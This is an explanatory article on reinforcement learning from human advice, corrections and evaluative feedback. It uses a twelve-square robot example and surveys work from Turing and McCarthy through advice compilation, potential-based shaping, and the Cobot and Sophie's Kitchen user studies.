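# Reinforcement learning from human advice, corrections and explanations

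## Learning from reward, and the other things a teacher can say

Reinforcement learning from human advice is a family of machine-learning methods in which a person helps a program learn a task by giving it more than a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program, or agent, tries actions, receives a number after each one and gradually learns to prefer actions that bring higher numbers. From this number, called a scalar reward, the agent can learn how well it did but not why. From the 1990s, researchers built agents that could also use rules, praise and blame, demonstrations, corrections and explanations. They hoped that these agents would learn faster and that teachers would have more influence over how the agents behaved.

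### States, actions and values

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probabilities that an action in one state will lead to another, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so later rewards count for less. The agent's policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state.

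As an example, a robot moves around a floor of twelve squares. It starts on a1 and moves one square north, south, east or west at a time. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays where it is.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | charger |
| **2** | | | stairwell | |
| **1** | start | | | |

Reaching the charger earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode (one run of the task). Falling into the stairwell also ends the episode, but earns 0. Every other move earns 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

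Two quantities measure how good the robot's prospects are. The state value V(s) is the discounted reward it can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is what it can expect if it first takes action a and follows its policy after that:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

V(s) = Σ π(s, a) Q(s, a)

The first sum runs over the states s′ that may come next, and the second runs over the actions. The advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than what the current policy would get on average in that state.

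Suppose the robot's policy is to go north until it reaches the top row and then east, except on b2, where it goes north half the time and east, into the stairwell, the other half. North from b2 reaches the charger on the third move, so Q(b2, north) = 0.9² = 0.81. Q(b2, east) is 0. The value of b2 is therefore 0.405, and the advantages are +0.405 for north and −0.405 for east. A detour west reaches the charger on the fifth move, so Q(b2, west) is about 0.656 and its advantage is +0.251. If the robot then learns always to go north from b2, the value of b2 rises to 0.81. The advantage of the step west falls to −0.154, even though its Q-value is the same, because the robot's policy has changed.

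### Why one number teaches slowly

The robot starts out knowing none of these values and has to estimate them from experience. Suppose that on an early run it goes east to b1, back west to a1, then north, east, north, east and east to the charger. Its rewards for the seven moves are six zeros and a 1. The first two moves cancelled each other out, and the step north from b2 kept it off the stairs, but all three earned the same reward of 0. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

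REINFORCE, a standard algorithm from 1992, adjusts the policy directly. It makes each action in the run more likely, with a weight of γᵗG, where t is the number of moves before the action and G is the discounted reward that followed it. In this run the weight is 0.9⁶, about 0.53, for each of the seven moves, so the pointless trip to b1 gets the same credit as the step that avoided the stairs. The difference between the two moves emerges only over many runs, because routes with a detour earn a little less (0.53 from the start, against 0.66 for a route of five moves).

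Q-learning, the best-known of the algorithms that estimate action values, makes a different use of the same run. After each move it shifts its estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

With a learning rate α of 0.5 and a table that starts at zero, the first success changes only the entry for the final step east from c3, which becomes 0.5. If the robot repeats the route, the second success raises the entry for b3 to 0.225, and the third raises the one for b2 to about 0.10. Each success updates the entry for one square further back, so on a five-move route the entry for the start square first changes on the fifth success. A fall down the stairs changes nothing in the table at first, because the robot receives 0 and the entry for that move is already 0.

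A designer can help by adding intermediate rewards, a technique called reward shaping. In their survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice*, Najar and Chetouani (2021) note that choosing such rewards well generally takes expert knowledge, that trial and error is slow on complex real-world problems, and that exploration can be unsafe. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, still counts sparse, delayed and weakly informative rewards among the central obstacles to efficient learning.

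### From the child machine to the Advice Taker

The idea of giving a learning machine something besides reward is older than reinforcement learning as a field. Turing (1950) proposed writing a program that simulated a child's mind and then educating it. He wrote that a simple child machine could work by punishment and reward. Events shortly before a punishment would become less likely to recur, and events that led up to a reward would become more likely to recur. He had tried this with one such machine and taught it a few things, but he considered his teaching method too unorthodox to call the experiment a success.

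Turing thought reward and punishment could be only part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil cannot exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would "feel very sore indeed". Turing therefore wanted other, "unemotional" channels of communication. The teacher would use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey orders in some symbolic language, and orders in that language would then greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

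Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2022) make a similar calculation for modern agents in *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit, while a recommendation of one action out of n carries at most log₂ n bits, or two bits for the robot with its four moves. The agent may gain less, because a robot that was about to go north anyway learns little from being told to.

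John McCarthy took the idea of instruction much further in a talk in November 1958. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed the Advice Taker, a program that would solve problems by manipulating sentences in a formal language. It would draw the immediate consequences of whatever it had been told and carry out any that were orders. People would improve its behaviour simply by making statements to it, and would need to know little about how it worked. McCarthy held that people could not expect a program to learn something they had no way to tell it, so telling had to come first. He also saw that learning from outcomes alone is hard on difficult problems, because decisive successes and failures are too rare.

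McCarthy distinguished imperative sentences ("go north") from declarative ones ("there is a stairwell on c2"). A machine can carry out imperatives quickly and without prior knowledge. Declaratives combine with what the machine already knows and have consequences beyond the case at hand. Their order matters less, and the instructor needs to know less about the machine's current state. McCarthy and Minsky described the project as a system for instructing a computer with both kinds of sentence, along with a new programming language for writing it, which became LISP. The Advice Taker was never implemented, and few people attempted anything like it before the late 1970s.

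Around 1980 Hayes-Roth and colleagues turned the proposal into a general procedure, and their system for a card-playing agent, which took its advice as LISP expressions, was the first advice-taker that anyone implemented. Later authors condensed the procedure into five steps. Here they are for a teacher who tells the robot to keep away from the stairs:

1. Request or receive the advice. The robot may ask for it, for instance after it has noticed a gap in its knowledge.
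2. Convert the advice into an internal representation, such as "do not enter c2".
3. Make it usable. "Do not enter c2" is not yet something the robot can act on; "on b2, do not go east" is.
4. Integrate it with what the robot already knows. *Automated Advice Taking*, a page of course notes from Cardiff University, warns of redundancy and contradictions at this point.
5. Judge its value, by checking whether the robot does better with the advice than without it.

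In most systems the designer settled the second step beforehand by fixing what each message meant. Najar and Chetouani object that this takes programming skill for every new task and stops teachers from using their own signals. They treat the last three steps as one process, which they call shaping, using the term more broadly than usual. They distinguish four places where a message can enter a reinforcement learner: the reward function, the value function, the policy, and the choice of a single action. *Creating Advice-Taking Reinforcement Learners* (Maclin and Shavlik, 1996), for example, let an agent refine the advice it received through further reinforcement learning.

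### Kinds of message

Najar and Chetouani call a teaching signal a demonstration if the teacher performs the task, and advice otherwise. They divide advice into general and contextual. General advice applies whatever the agent is doing, so the teacher can give it before learning starts. It may be a constraint, or an instruction in the form of an if-then rule or a step-by-step plan. Contextual advice depends on the agent's state, and the agent has to work out part of its meaning from when the teacher gives it.

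Contextual advice about the next action is guidance. In the narrow sense, guidance picks out a few of the possible actions, and when it picks out only one, Najar and Chetouani call it a contextual instruction. Contextual advice about a past action is feedback, which can be evaluative or corrective. Evaluative feedback expresses approval or disapproval of what the agent did. It may be a number between −1 and 1, a press of a "right" or "wrong" button, a spoken "Bravo!", or a preference for one recorded run over another. Corrective feedback, or correction, also specifies what the agent should have done.

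The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Various authors have used "advice" for preferences between actions, limits on action values, explanations, feedback and even demonstrations. "Feedback" usually means evaluative feedback but sometimes means corrective feedback. Bignold and colleagues use "evaluative advice" for criticism of past behaviour and "informative advice" for help with an upcoming decision. Classifications of the same algorithm can also differ. Najar and Chetouani's survey lists Advise, a method that Griffith and colleagues published in 2013, under evaluative feedback, while Bignold and colleagues present it as a way to recommend actions. Using "advice" only for a statement of what to do under given conditions causes the least confusion, because it separates such rules from evaluations of behaviour.

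Apart from the charger and the stairwell, the robot can stand on ten squares and try four moves from each, so it has forty moves to learn about.

| Signal | Message to the robot | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward | 1, on reaching the charger | Nothing directly | Which of the moves earned it |
| General constraint | "Never enter the stairwell." | The four moves that lead into c2 | The other 36 moves, and where the charger is |
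| General instruction | "Below the top row go north; in the top row go east." | Three of the four moves on every square | Whether the rule is right everywhere |
| Guidance | On b2: "North or west." | East and south from b2 | Which of the two to take; all other squares |
| Contextual instruction | On b2: "Go north." | The other three moves from b2 | All other squares |
| Evaluative feedback | After a step west from b2: "Bad." | West from b2 | Which of the other three moves to take |
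| Correction | After a step west from b2: "You should have gone north." | West, east and south from b2 | All other squares, and the reason |
| Explanation | After a fall from b2: "That was wrong because c2 is a stairwell." | All four moves into c2 | Where to go instead |
| Demonstration | The teacher steers the robot north twice, then east three times | Nothing, strictly | The five squares off the route; whether other routes are as good |

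The general instruction covers the most squares. It is right on nine of the ten, but from c1 it sends the robot north into the stairwell. A robot that starts on a1 and obeys the rule never visits c1, so the mistake would stay hidden until someone started the robot somewhere else. The fifth step of advice-taking is meant for such cases, but a robot can judge a rule only where it has tried it.

"Bad" can be hard to interpret. Said after the step west, it does not rule out going east, which leads to the stairwell. A teacher who had just watched the robot fall half the time might well have said "Good" about the same step, since its advantage under the policy that produced those falls was +0.251. Some algorithms add the verdict to the reward, while TAMER, a framework from 2009, treats it as a judgement of the last action alone. A preference between two whole runs brings back the original difficulty,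 because the robot still has to work out which move made one run better.

The explanation rules out the same four moves as the constraint, although the teacher was talking about only one of them. It could also apply on a different floor, provided the robot can recognise a stairwell. The demonstration is a weaker guide than it first seems, because there are four safe five-move routes from a1 to the charger and the teacher has shown one without indicating whether the other three would be acceptable.

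These messages also require different knowledge from the teacher. Bignold and colleagues observe that a person can give verdicts without knowing how to solve the task, as long as they can recognise a good result, but a person who recommends actions has to know the right one in advance. They add that recommending actions takes more work as the environment and the number of actions grow. A wrong recommendation can do lasting damage, because an agent that never tries an action its teacher warned against may never discover that the action was the best one.

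## Advice: rules given to a learner

A teacher has to state a rule only once. A robot told not to step into a stairwell can apply the rule on every square next to one, including squares it has never visited. It is hard to get a sentence into a program whose knowledge consists of numbers. In *Incorporating Advice into Agents That Learn from Reinforcements* (1994), Maclin and Shavlik did this by translating each rule into a small piece of neural network and attaching it to the network the learner was already training.

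### From a rule to weights

Their agent was a Q-learner that kept its action values in a neural network instead of a table. The network's inputs described what the agent sensed, and each output was the Q-value of one action. Each hidden unit between the inputs and outputs multiplied each of its inputs by a weight, added up the results and a constant (the bias), and converted the total into a number between 0 and 1. Q-learning trains the network by changing its weights so that the output for the chosen action moves towards the same target as a table entry would.

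A person watched the agent play a video game and could write an instruction at any time in a simple programming language. Course slides by Nandivada (2000), *Artificial Neural Networks (1 of 4)*, reproduce two examples. In one, the agent should move east and then north if an enemy is near to the west and an obstacle is near to the north. In the other, if an enemy is near and the agent is surrounded but can push an obstacle east, it should repeatedly push east and move east until it can no longer push or is no longer surrounded. The designer has to define terms such as "near", "west" and "surrounded" beforehand, because the agent senses only the percentage of each surrounding sector that each type of object fills.

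A compiler then turns the instruction into hidden units. Maclin and Shavlik extended the KBANN method, which Towell and Shavlik set out in *Knowledge-Based Artificial Neural Networks* (1994). KBANN turns rules in propositional logic into a network and then trains it on examples, so that the rules and the data can each make up for gaps in the other. For a rule that requires n conditions to hold at once, it gives each condition a weight of 4 and the unit a bias of −4(n − ½).

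The instruction about the enemy and the obstacle has two conditions, so the bias is −6. If each condition counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it does not, the unit behaves like this:

| Enemy near to the west | Obstacle near to the north | Weighted sum | Output of the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 4 + 4 − 6 = 2 | 0.88 |
| Yes | No | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| No | Yes | 4 − 6 = −2 | 0.12 |
| No | No | −6 | 0.002 |

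The unit is nearly on when both conditions hold and nearly off otherwise. A link from it to the "move east" output raises the value of that action whenever the unit is on. Suppose the link has a weight of 0.5, and that before the advice the network valued moving east at 0.40 and moving south at 0.60. When both conditions are true, the value of moving east rises by 0.5 × 0.88 to 0.84, and the agent goes east. When only one is true, the value rises to 0.46, and the agent still goes south.

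The network needs some memory to carry out the instruction's second step, moving north. The compiler adds another hidden unit, whose inputs are the first unit's state at the previous time step and the agent's previous action. This unit turns on only if the rule applied at that time step and the agent moved east, and it then raises the value of moving north. If the agent did something else, the plan ends. Loops work the same way, with units that pass activity back and forth until the exit condition holds.

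Q-learning can then change the new weights like any others. Suppose the agent follows the advice and things go badly, so that the target for moving east is 0.20 instead of 0.84. With a learning rate of 0.5, the error reduces the weight of the link from 0.5 to about 0.22. The value of moving east falls to 0.59 even if no other weight changes, and the agent prefers south again.

Training can also alter a rule's conditions, for example by adding an exception that the observer never stated. KBANN gives each unit weak links to inputs that the rule does not mention. If moving east goes badly only when there is a wall to the east, repeated errors push the weight of the link from the "wall" input below zero. Once the weight reaches −4, the sum is −2 when all three conditions are true, so the unit stays nearly off.

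### What the advice was worth in the game

The test game used a grid, which was seven squares by seven according to Gustafson's student review of the paper. A run could last up to 500 steps. The agent could move or push in any of four directions, or do nothing. It earned 0.7 for each object it collected and 0.9 for each enemy it eliminated by pushing an obstacle into it, and lost 1 if an enemy caught it.

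Maclin and Shavlik trained agents for 1,000 episodes, gave them one of four pieces of advice and trained them for another 2,000. The baseline agents trained for 3,000 episodes without advice. Nandivada gives these averages per episode:

| Advice | Total reward | Enemies eliminated | Objects collected | Actions survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 0.15 | 3.09 | 32.7 |
| Simple moves | 1.92 | 0.28 | 3.79 | 39.6 |
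| Non-local moves | 2.01 | 0.26 | 3.95 | 39.1 |
| Eliminating enemies | 1.87 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 38.3 |
| What to do when surrounded | 1.72 | 0.30 | 3.48 | 46.2 |

All four pieces of advice raised the total reward, by 30% to 52%. Maclin and Shavlik reported the gains as significant at the 99% level, though Nandivada complains that they did not name the statistical test. The other columns show that the agents' behavior changed in the direction of the advice. Agents given advice on eliminating enemies eliminated almost three times as many as the baseline, and those given advice on what to do when surrounded survived longest. Neither group had the highest total, because most of the reward in this game came from collecting objects.

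In another experiment the observer gave the advice at the start, after 1,000 episodes or after 2,000. The agents ended at about the same level in each case, so a teacher could watch for a while to see what the agent was doing wrong before giving advice, with little effect on its final performance.

These comparisons show how much reward the agents earned after equal experience, but not how many episodes a piece of advice replaced. Gustafson did not find the results overwhelming, and suspected that the extra units might even need more training than the original network.

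The 1994 version accepted only one piece of advice. In their longer 1996 article, Maclin and Shavlik found that further advice brought further gains, and that their method did better than a naive technique for using the same advice. Compiling a rule into the network has an advantage over simply obeying it, because an agent that simply obeyed would move east every time the two conditions held, even if a wall was in the way.

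### One action at a time

Two years before the first of these papers, Clouse and Utgoff (1992) tried a simpler arrangement. A teacher watched the learner and could name an action for it to take immediately. The message was just one of the learner's own actions, so the arrangement required no programming language or compiler. This is guidance rather than advice, so a teacher who wanted to keep the robot off the stairs would have to watch and step in every time it came near them.

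In later work published in 1996, Clouse replaced the person with an automated teacher of moderate skill and concluded that too much advice could hold the learner back. A learner that is always told what to do rarely sees the results of other actions.

### Advice in English

Kuhlmann, Stone and colleagues (2004), in *Guiding a Reinforcement Learner with Natural Language Advice*, wanted to let teachers give advice in ordinary sentences. They worked on simulated robot soccer, where coaches already had a formal language, CLANG, for instructing teams. The researchers took 500 CLANG statements from a 2003 coaching competition, wrote an English version of each, and trained a program called SILT to translate from English into CLANG.

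SILT learns rules that replace a phrase with a piece of CLANG. In a sentence about when player 2 should pass to player 10, one rule turns "player 2 has the ball" into a condition and another turns "pass to player 10" into an action. A third attaches the action to the player who should perform it, and a fourth joins the condition and the instruction into a complete statement. SILT translated about a third of the sentences it had not seen in training completely correctly, and most of its other translations were mostly correct. A mostly correct translation may still give a learner bad advice, since changing one symbol can turn "8 metres" into "18 metres".

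The other half of the work tested how advice in CLANG affected a learner. In a game called keepaway, three keepers tried to keep the ball from two takers in a square 20 metres wide. The keeper with the ball could hold it or pass to either teammate. It earned a constant reward for each moment the episode lasted, and it learned to predict, from 13 distances and angles, how long the episode would last after each choice.

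Kuhlmann and colleagues left this learner unchanged and added a separate "advice unit". When a rule's conditions were met, the unit added 2.0 to the value of the recommended action, or subtracted 2.0 if the rule advised against the action. The learning algorithm then used the sum of the learned value and the advice. If holding the ball was worth 10 in some situation and the unit added 2, the learned part would eventually settle at 8. The learner could therefore cancel a rule without anyone deleting it. The advice could also refer to things that were not among the learner's 13 inputs.

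The researchers wrote four rules from first impressions, after watching the players train:

- Hold the ball if no opponent is within 8 metres.
- Pass to a teammate in another quarter of the field if there are no opponents in that quarter.
- Pass to a teammate if there is no opponent in the lane between you.
- Do not pass along the edge of the field.

They ran five trials with each rule and compared them with five trials without advice. The rules about holding and about free quarters gave consistently longer episodes, and the rule about open lanes helped less. The rule against passing along the edge brought no consistent benefit, although it seemed to help in one trial. The researchers were surprised that even the rule about holding did not make the keepers learn faster. The keepers played better with it, but their performance took about as long to level off as without advice.

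Combining two or more rules usually worked better than no advice but worse than using the same rules individually. Kuhlmann and colleagues suspected that conflicting rules cancelled each other out. For example, when no opponent is within 8 metres and a passing lane is open, one rule adds 2.0 to holding and another adds 2.0 to passing, so the difference between the two actions doesn't change. The rules were also easier to apply in this experiment than in a normal match, because players had a 360-degree view instead of the simulator's usual 90-degree cone, so the advice unit could always check whether a condition held.

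### Advice as a soft constraint

The compiler and the advice unit both put a rule into the learner once and leave it to later experience to wear the rule down. Maclin, Shavlik and colleagues (2005), in *Knowledge-Based Support-Vector Regression for Reinforcement Learning*, kept the rule in force and attached a price to breaking it. Their learner represents the value of each action as a weighted sum of features, w · x + b. It collects a batch of experience and then looks for the weights that minimise

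size of the weights + C × misfit to the data + μ × violation of the advice

The first term favours simple models. The constant C sets the penalty for a mismatch with experience, and μ sets the penalty for a mismatch with the advice. A very large μ makes the advice almost binding, while a small one lets the data soon outweigh it. A kernel version of the method can represent curved relationships, but Maclin and colleagues used the linear version because it is easier to understand and handles large problems better.

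In one rule from the Wisconsin group's soccer work, a player within 15 metres of the goal with a wide enough angle past the goalkeeper should prefer shooting to passing. Suppose a simplified rule uses only the distance x and requires shooting to be worth at least 0.1 more than passing whenever x ≤ 15. Suppose also that fitting the data alone gives a difference of 0.4 − 0.03x between the values of the two actions. At 10 metres the difference is 0.1, which just satisfies the rule. At 15 metres it is −0.05, which is 0.15 too low. The optimiser can keep this line and incur a penalty of 0.15μ, or raise the line to reduce the penalty but fit the data less well.

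The rule covers infinitely many distances, but the optimiser does not have to check them one by one. Write the condition of a rule as a set of linear inequalities, Bx ≤ d. If some situation satisfies them, the requirement that w · x + b ≥ β in every such situation is equivalent to the existence of a list of non-negative numbers u with

Bᵀu + w = 0 and b − d · u ≥ β

This is because w · x then equals −u · Bx, which is at least −u · d. In the example, u is 0.03 and b − d · u is 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05, the same worst case as before. Each rule therefore adds only a few linear constraints to a problem that standard software can solve. The penalty μ applies to the slack variables, which are the amounts by which the solution may miss these constraints.

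Maclin and colleagues tested the method on keepaway and found that the learner could use advice effectively. A related version accepted preferences such as "shoot rather than pass", so the teacher did not have to give a numerical value for how good a shot was.

The same group then had a program write the rules. In *Advice Taking and Transfer Learning*, Torrey, Walker and colleagues write that reinforcement learners, unlike natural learners, typically cannot take advice and cannot adjust to situations outside the problem they were trained on. The group used advice to address both limitations. In *Skill Acquisition Via Transfer Learning and Advice Taking*, Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues describe a system that examines an agent's experience in one task and uses inductive logic programming, a method for finding logical rules that fit a set of examples, to work out when each action succeeded.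 The system then gives those rules as advice to a learner in another task.

A person still has to specify which objects and actions in the old task correspond to which in the new one. In one transfer, the agent moved from keepaway to BreakAway, a game where the aim is to score. Both games involve passing, but keepaway has no goal, so its rules cannot cover shooting. The person can add their own advice along with the mapping. Rules for keeping the ball may also be wrong for a team that needs to score, which is why the soft constraint matters. Torrey, Shavlik and colleagues, who transferred rules among three soccer tasks in *Transfer Learning via Advice Taking*, stress that the learner can benefit from imperfect rules.

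### Rewarding the learner for following advice

The designer can also build a teacher's advice into the reward by adding a bonus when the agent does what the teacher recommended. This is simple and leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, but it can change which behaviour is best. Suppose the robot earns a bonus of 0.2 each time it steps north from b1 to b2. From b1, going on to the charger is worth 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.81, or about 0.93. Stepping north and back south forever is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.81), or about 1.05. A robot that learns perfectly will therefore keep moving between the two squares and never charge.

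In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell found a form of bonus that cannot do this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(s), called its potential, with a potential of 0 for the states that end the episode. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If b2 has a potential of 0.2 and every other square has 0, the robot gets a reward of 0.18 for stepping from b1 to b2 and a penalty of 0.2 for stepping back. The penalty comes one step later, so the discount factor reduces it to 0.18, which cancels the reward.

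The same cancellation happens on any route. Over a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and what remains depends only on where the run started. The action values with the bonus are Q(s, a) − Φ(s). On b2, the best possible values of going north, west and east fall from 0.81, 0.656 and 0 to 0.61, 0.456 and −0.2. Every action loses the same amount, so the best action doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Any other form of bonus changes the best policy in some task, so a designer who knows nothing about the task's dynamics and rewards cannot rely on it.

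A potential of this kind rates places, while advice usually concerns actions. Wiewiora, working with Cottrell and Elkan, extended the method in 2003 by giving a potential to each pair of state and action. In the version they called look-ahead advice, the bonus is

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the next action. The sum now leaves −Φ(s, a), which differs from one action to another, so the learner needs an extra step. Suppose the teacher recommends going north from b2 with a potential of 0.5. The robot eventually learns a value of 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 for north, which is less than the 0.656 for west, and the advice appears to have backfired. Wiewiora and colleagues therefore had the agent choose the action with the highest value of Q(s, a) + Φ(s, a). At the beginning, when all the learned values are 0, the agent follows the advice. By the end the potentials have cancelled and it follows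 the true values.

Wiewiora also showed that shaping with state potentials has the same effect on a Q-learner as starting its table at those potentials instead of at zero. A corresponding result holds for look-ahead advice, because the sum of the learned values and Φ follows the ordinary Q-learning rule. The advice unit in keepaway also adds potentials, of +2.0 and −2.0, to the learned values. In all these cases, the advice acts as an initial guess about an action's value.

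### When the advice is wrong

The guarantee covers only what the learner eventually learns, and only if it keeps trying every action in every state. Bad advice can still cause many failures before then. Suppose the teacher mistakes the position of the stairwell and recommends going east from b2, with a potential of 0.5. A learner that stores its values in a table then starts with 0.5 for that move and 0 for the others, so the robot goes east and falls. With a learning rate of 0.5, successive falls reduce the value to 0.25, 0.125 and 0.0625, but never to 0. If the robot always took the action with the highest value, it would fall on every visit to b2. It learns to avoid the stairwell only because it sometimes moves at random and finds the charger. Three successful trips through b2 raise the value for north to about 0.10, which is more than the 0.0625 left for east after three falls, so the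 robot then prefers north.

The robot has much less chance to discover a wrong warning than a wrong recommendation, which it tests every time it obeys. Suppose the teacher warns against going north from b2, with a potential of −0.5, and the robot has learned everything else about the floor. It goes west and takes the five-move detour, which is worth 0.656. Each time it tries north, the entry for north moves halfway towards the true value of 0.81: from −0.5 to 0.155, 0.48, 0.65 and 0.73. North becomes the preferred move after the fourth try. If the robot moves at random one time in ten, it picks north by chance about once in 40 visits, so it will need around 160 visits to b2 to correct the warning.

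Maclin and Shavlik's network has no such guarantee, because Q-learning with a neural network may not settle on the true values. They relied on training to weaken bad advice, as in the example of the wall. Kuhlmann and colleagues cite Maclin's 1995 dissertation as showing that an agent can recover reasonably quickly from poor advice.

Advice that is right in most states raises a different problem. The rule "below the top row go north; in the top row go east", for example, goes wrong only on c1, just below the stairwell. In a table, a fall from c1 changes only the entry for that move, and the rule keeps its influence everywhere else. In a network, every square where the rule applies shares the same hidden unit and outgoing link, so a fall from c1 also weakens the good advice on a1 and b1. With more experience the network can learn an exception for c1, but only if its inputs distinguish c1 from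 the other squares. The learner with soft constraints has a similar problem. It may break the rule where the data contradict it, but a linear model has one set of weights for each action, so a change that fits c1 better will also shift the values of other squares.

Another way to limit the damage is to use advice only to decide what to explore, without changing the learned values. In 2017 researchers did this with advice written in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A teacher can say "always avoid the stairwell" or "eventually reach the charger", and can put several conditions in order, which a rule about a single moment cannot do.

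The method builds on R-MAX, an algorithm that records where each action leads and plans with the resulting model. R-MAX assumes that any action it has not tried often enough leads to the highest possible reward, so it keeps planning to visit unfamiliar parts of the task. In the modified version, the advice determines which of the untried actions the agent explores first. The designer must also supply a function that estimates how many steps away the agent is from making a condition true. On randomly generated grid worlds, good advice reduced the training steps the agent needed to find a strong policy.

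Misleading advice delays this learner but does not determine its final behaviour. The researchers proved that it converges to an optimal policy when the outcomes of actions are certain, and to a near-optimal one when they are not. The method was limited to tasks with separate, countable states. An agent that can overcome any wrong warning must also test actions it was correctly warned against, because it cannot know beforehand which warnings are right. On the robot's floor, the advice to avoid the stairwell would delay the four moves into c2, but the robot might still try each of them once.

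## Praise and blame treated as reward

A teacher who cannot state a rule may still be able to tell whether the robot has just acted sensibly. A designer can turn that judgement into a number, such as +1 for "Good" and −1 for "Bad", and give it to an ordinary reinforcement learner as reward. If the task already has a reward R, the learner maximises R + H, where H is the teacher's number. Otherwise, H is the only reward.

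Treating praise and blame as reward works only if people give them in roughly the way an environment gives reward. The same action in the same situation should always receive the same number, and that number should refer to what the agent has just done. The behaviour with the highest total should also be the behaviour the teacher wants. Two experiments with ordinary users showed how far people depart from these conditions.

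### Cobot and the users who went quiet

LambdaMOO was a text-based online world where users moved between rooms, talked, and typed verbs such as "hug" to act on one another. Cobot was a program that logged in like any other user and spent most of its time in a busy public room. At first it only responded to people. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) reports that it became popular once it could answer questions about who interacted with whom. The share of events in the room directed at it rose from 3 in 1,000 to more than 50 in 1,000.

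In May 2000, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues let Cobot act unprompted and learn from its audience (*Cobot*, 2001). Every few minutes it chose one of nine actions. It could stay silent, raise a topic in one of four ways, start a "roll call" (a word game in which users sign up to a sentiment) in one of two ways, comment on the mood of the room, or introduce two users to each other. Anyone could respond by typing "reward" or "punish". Verbs such as "hug" and "spank" also counted, but for less. Cobot credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to the action it had just taken, and the algorithm passed some of the credit back to earlier actions. It learned a separate policy for each user and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room, so that one enthusiastic trainer could not decide its behaviour for everyone.

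In five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and received 3,171 rewards or punishments from 254 users, about one for every 20 actions. Most people soon lost interest: 218 users gave feedback 20 times or fewer, and only 15 gave it 50 times or more. The average reward went down, so the experiment failed by the usual measure.

Cobot had nevertheless learned what some users liked. User M gave feedback 594 times, and Cobot's policy for M chose roll calls with probability 0.99. User S, who gave feedback 69 times, preferred comments on the mood of the room, and Cobot's policy for S chose them with probability 0.38, compared with 0.11 for a random choice. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards roll calls when M entered the room and shifted back when M left. For most other users the policy stayed close to random, because they had given too little feedback or shown no clear preference.

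Isbell and colleagues give two reasons for the falling average. LambdaMOO's users valued novelty, so an action that amused them in May could irritate them by September. Users also responded less once Cobot was doing what they wanted, because they saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour or to punish an occasional mistake. M and S both gave less feedback over time, although Cobot had by then adapted to them. The total amount of feedback, counting punishments as positive numbers, also fell, whereas growing annoyance should have brought more punishment. However, boredom could also have reduced feedback, and the logs are not enough to fully distinguish it from satisfaction.

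The effect of silence depends on the learning algorithm. Suppose praise has raised a Q-learner's value for a roll call to 0.8, and the satisfied user then stops responding. With a learning rate of 0.5 and no later rewards, four unanswered roll calls reduce the value to 0.05, and the agent unlearns what the user liked. REINFORCE multiplies each change to the policy by the reward that followed, so four unanswered roll calls would leave the policy unchanged. Cobot used a policy-gradient method, from the same family as REINFORCE.

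### Teaching an agent to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, studied people teaching a definite task. They built a video game, Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot had to learn to bake a cake by putting flour and eggs in a bowl, stirring them with a spoon, pouring the batter into a tray and putting the tray in the oven. The kitchen had about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each. The agent was a standard Q-learner. Disasters, such as putting the eggs in the oven, earned a reward of −1 and restarted the task.

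The 18 participants could send the agent a number between −1 and 1 at any time by dragging the mouse. They could also click on an object to show what the message was about. The learner ignored the clicks and treated every message as ordinary reward, but the researchers recorded them to find out what people meant. The researchers told participants that they could give feedback but could not tell the agent what to do. Seventeen of the 18 taught the task successfully, so ordinary Q-learning could learn from their messages.

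Many of the messages, however, did not mean what the algorithm assumed. Fifteen participants rewarded the empty bowl or the empty tray while it was still on the shelf. No correct sequence of actions had led to that situation, so the reward could only have been a suggestion to use the object next. Eight participants gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the object the agent had last used.

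When a teacher gives a reward to suggest the next action, a Q-learner credits it to the action it has just taken. Suppose the agent has just put the flour back on the shelf, and the teacher clicks on the bowl and sends +1, meaning "take this next". With the game's learning rate of 0.3 and all values still at zero, the value of putting down the flour rises to 0.3, and the value of picking up the bowl stays at zero. The agent favours the actions with the highest values, so the next time it stands there with the flour, it will tend to put it down again.

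Participants also praised more than they blamed, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Most already favoured praise in the first quarter of training, well before the agent was behaving correctly. Some said in interviews that they thought the agent would learn better from positive feedback. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that another reason may be that a Q-learner shows no immediate reaction to a punishment. It only lowers a value in its table, so a teacher may conclude that it has ignored the punishment.

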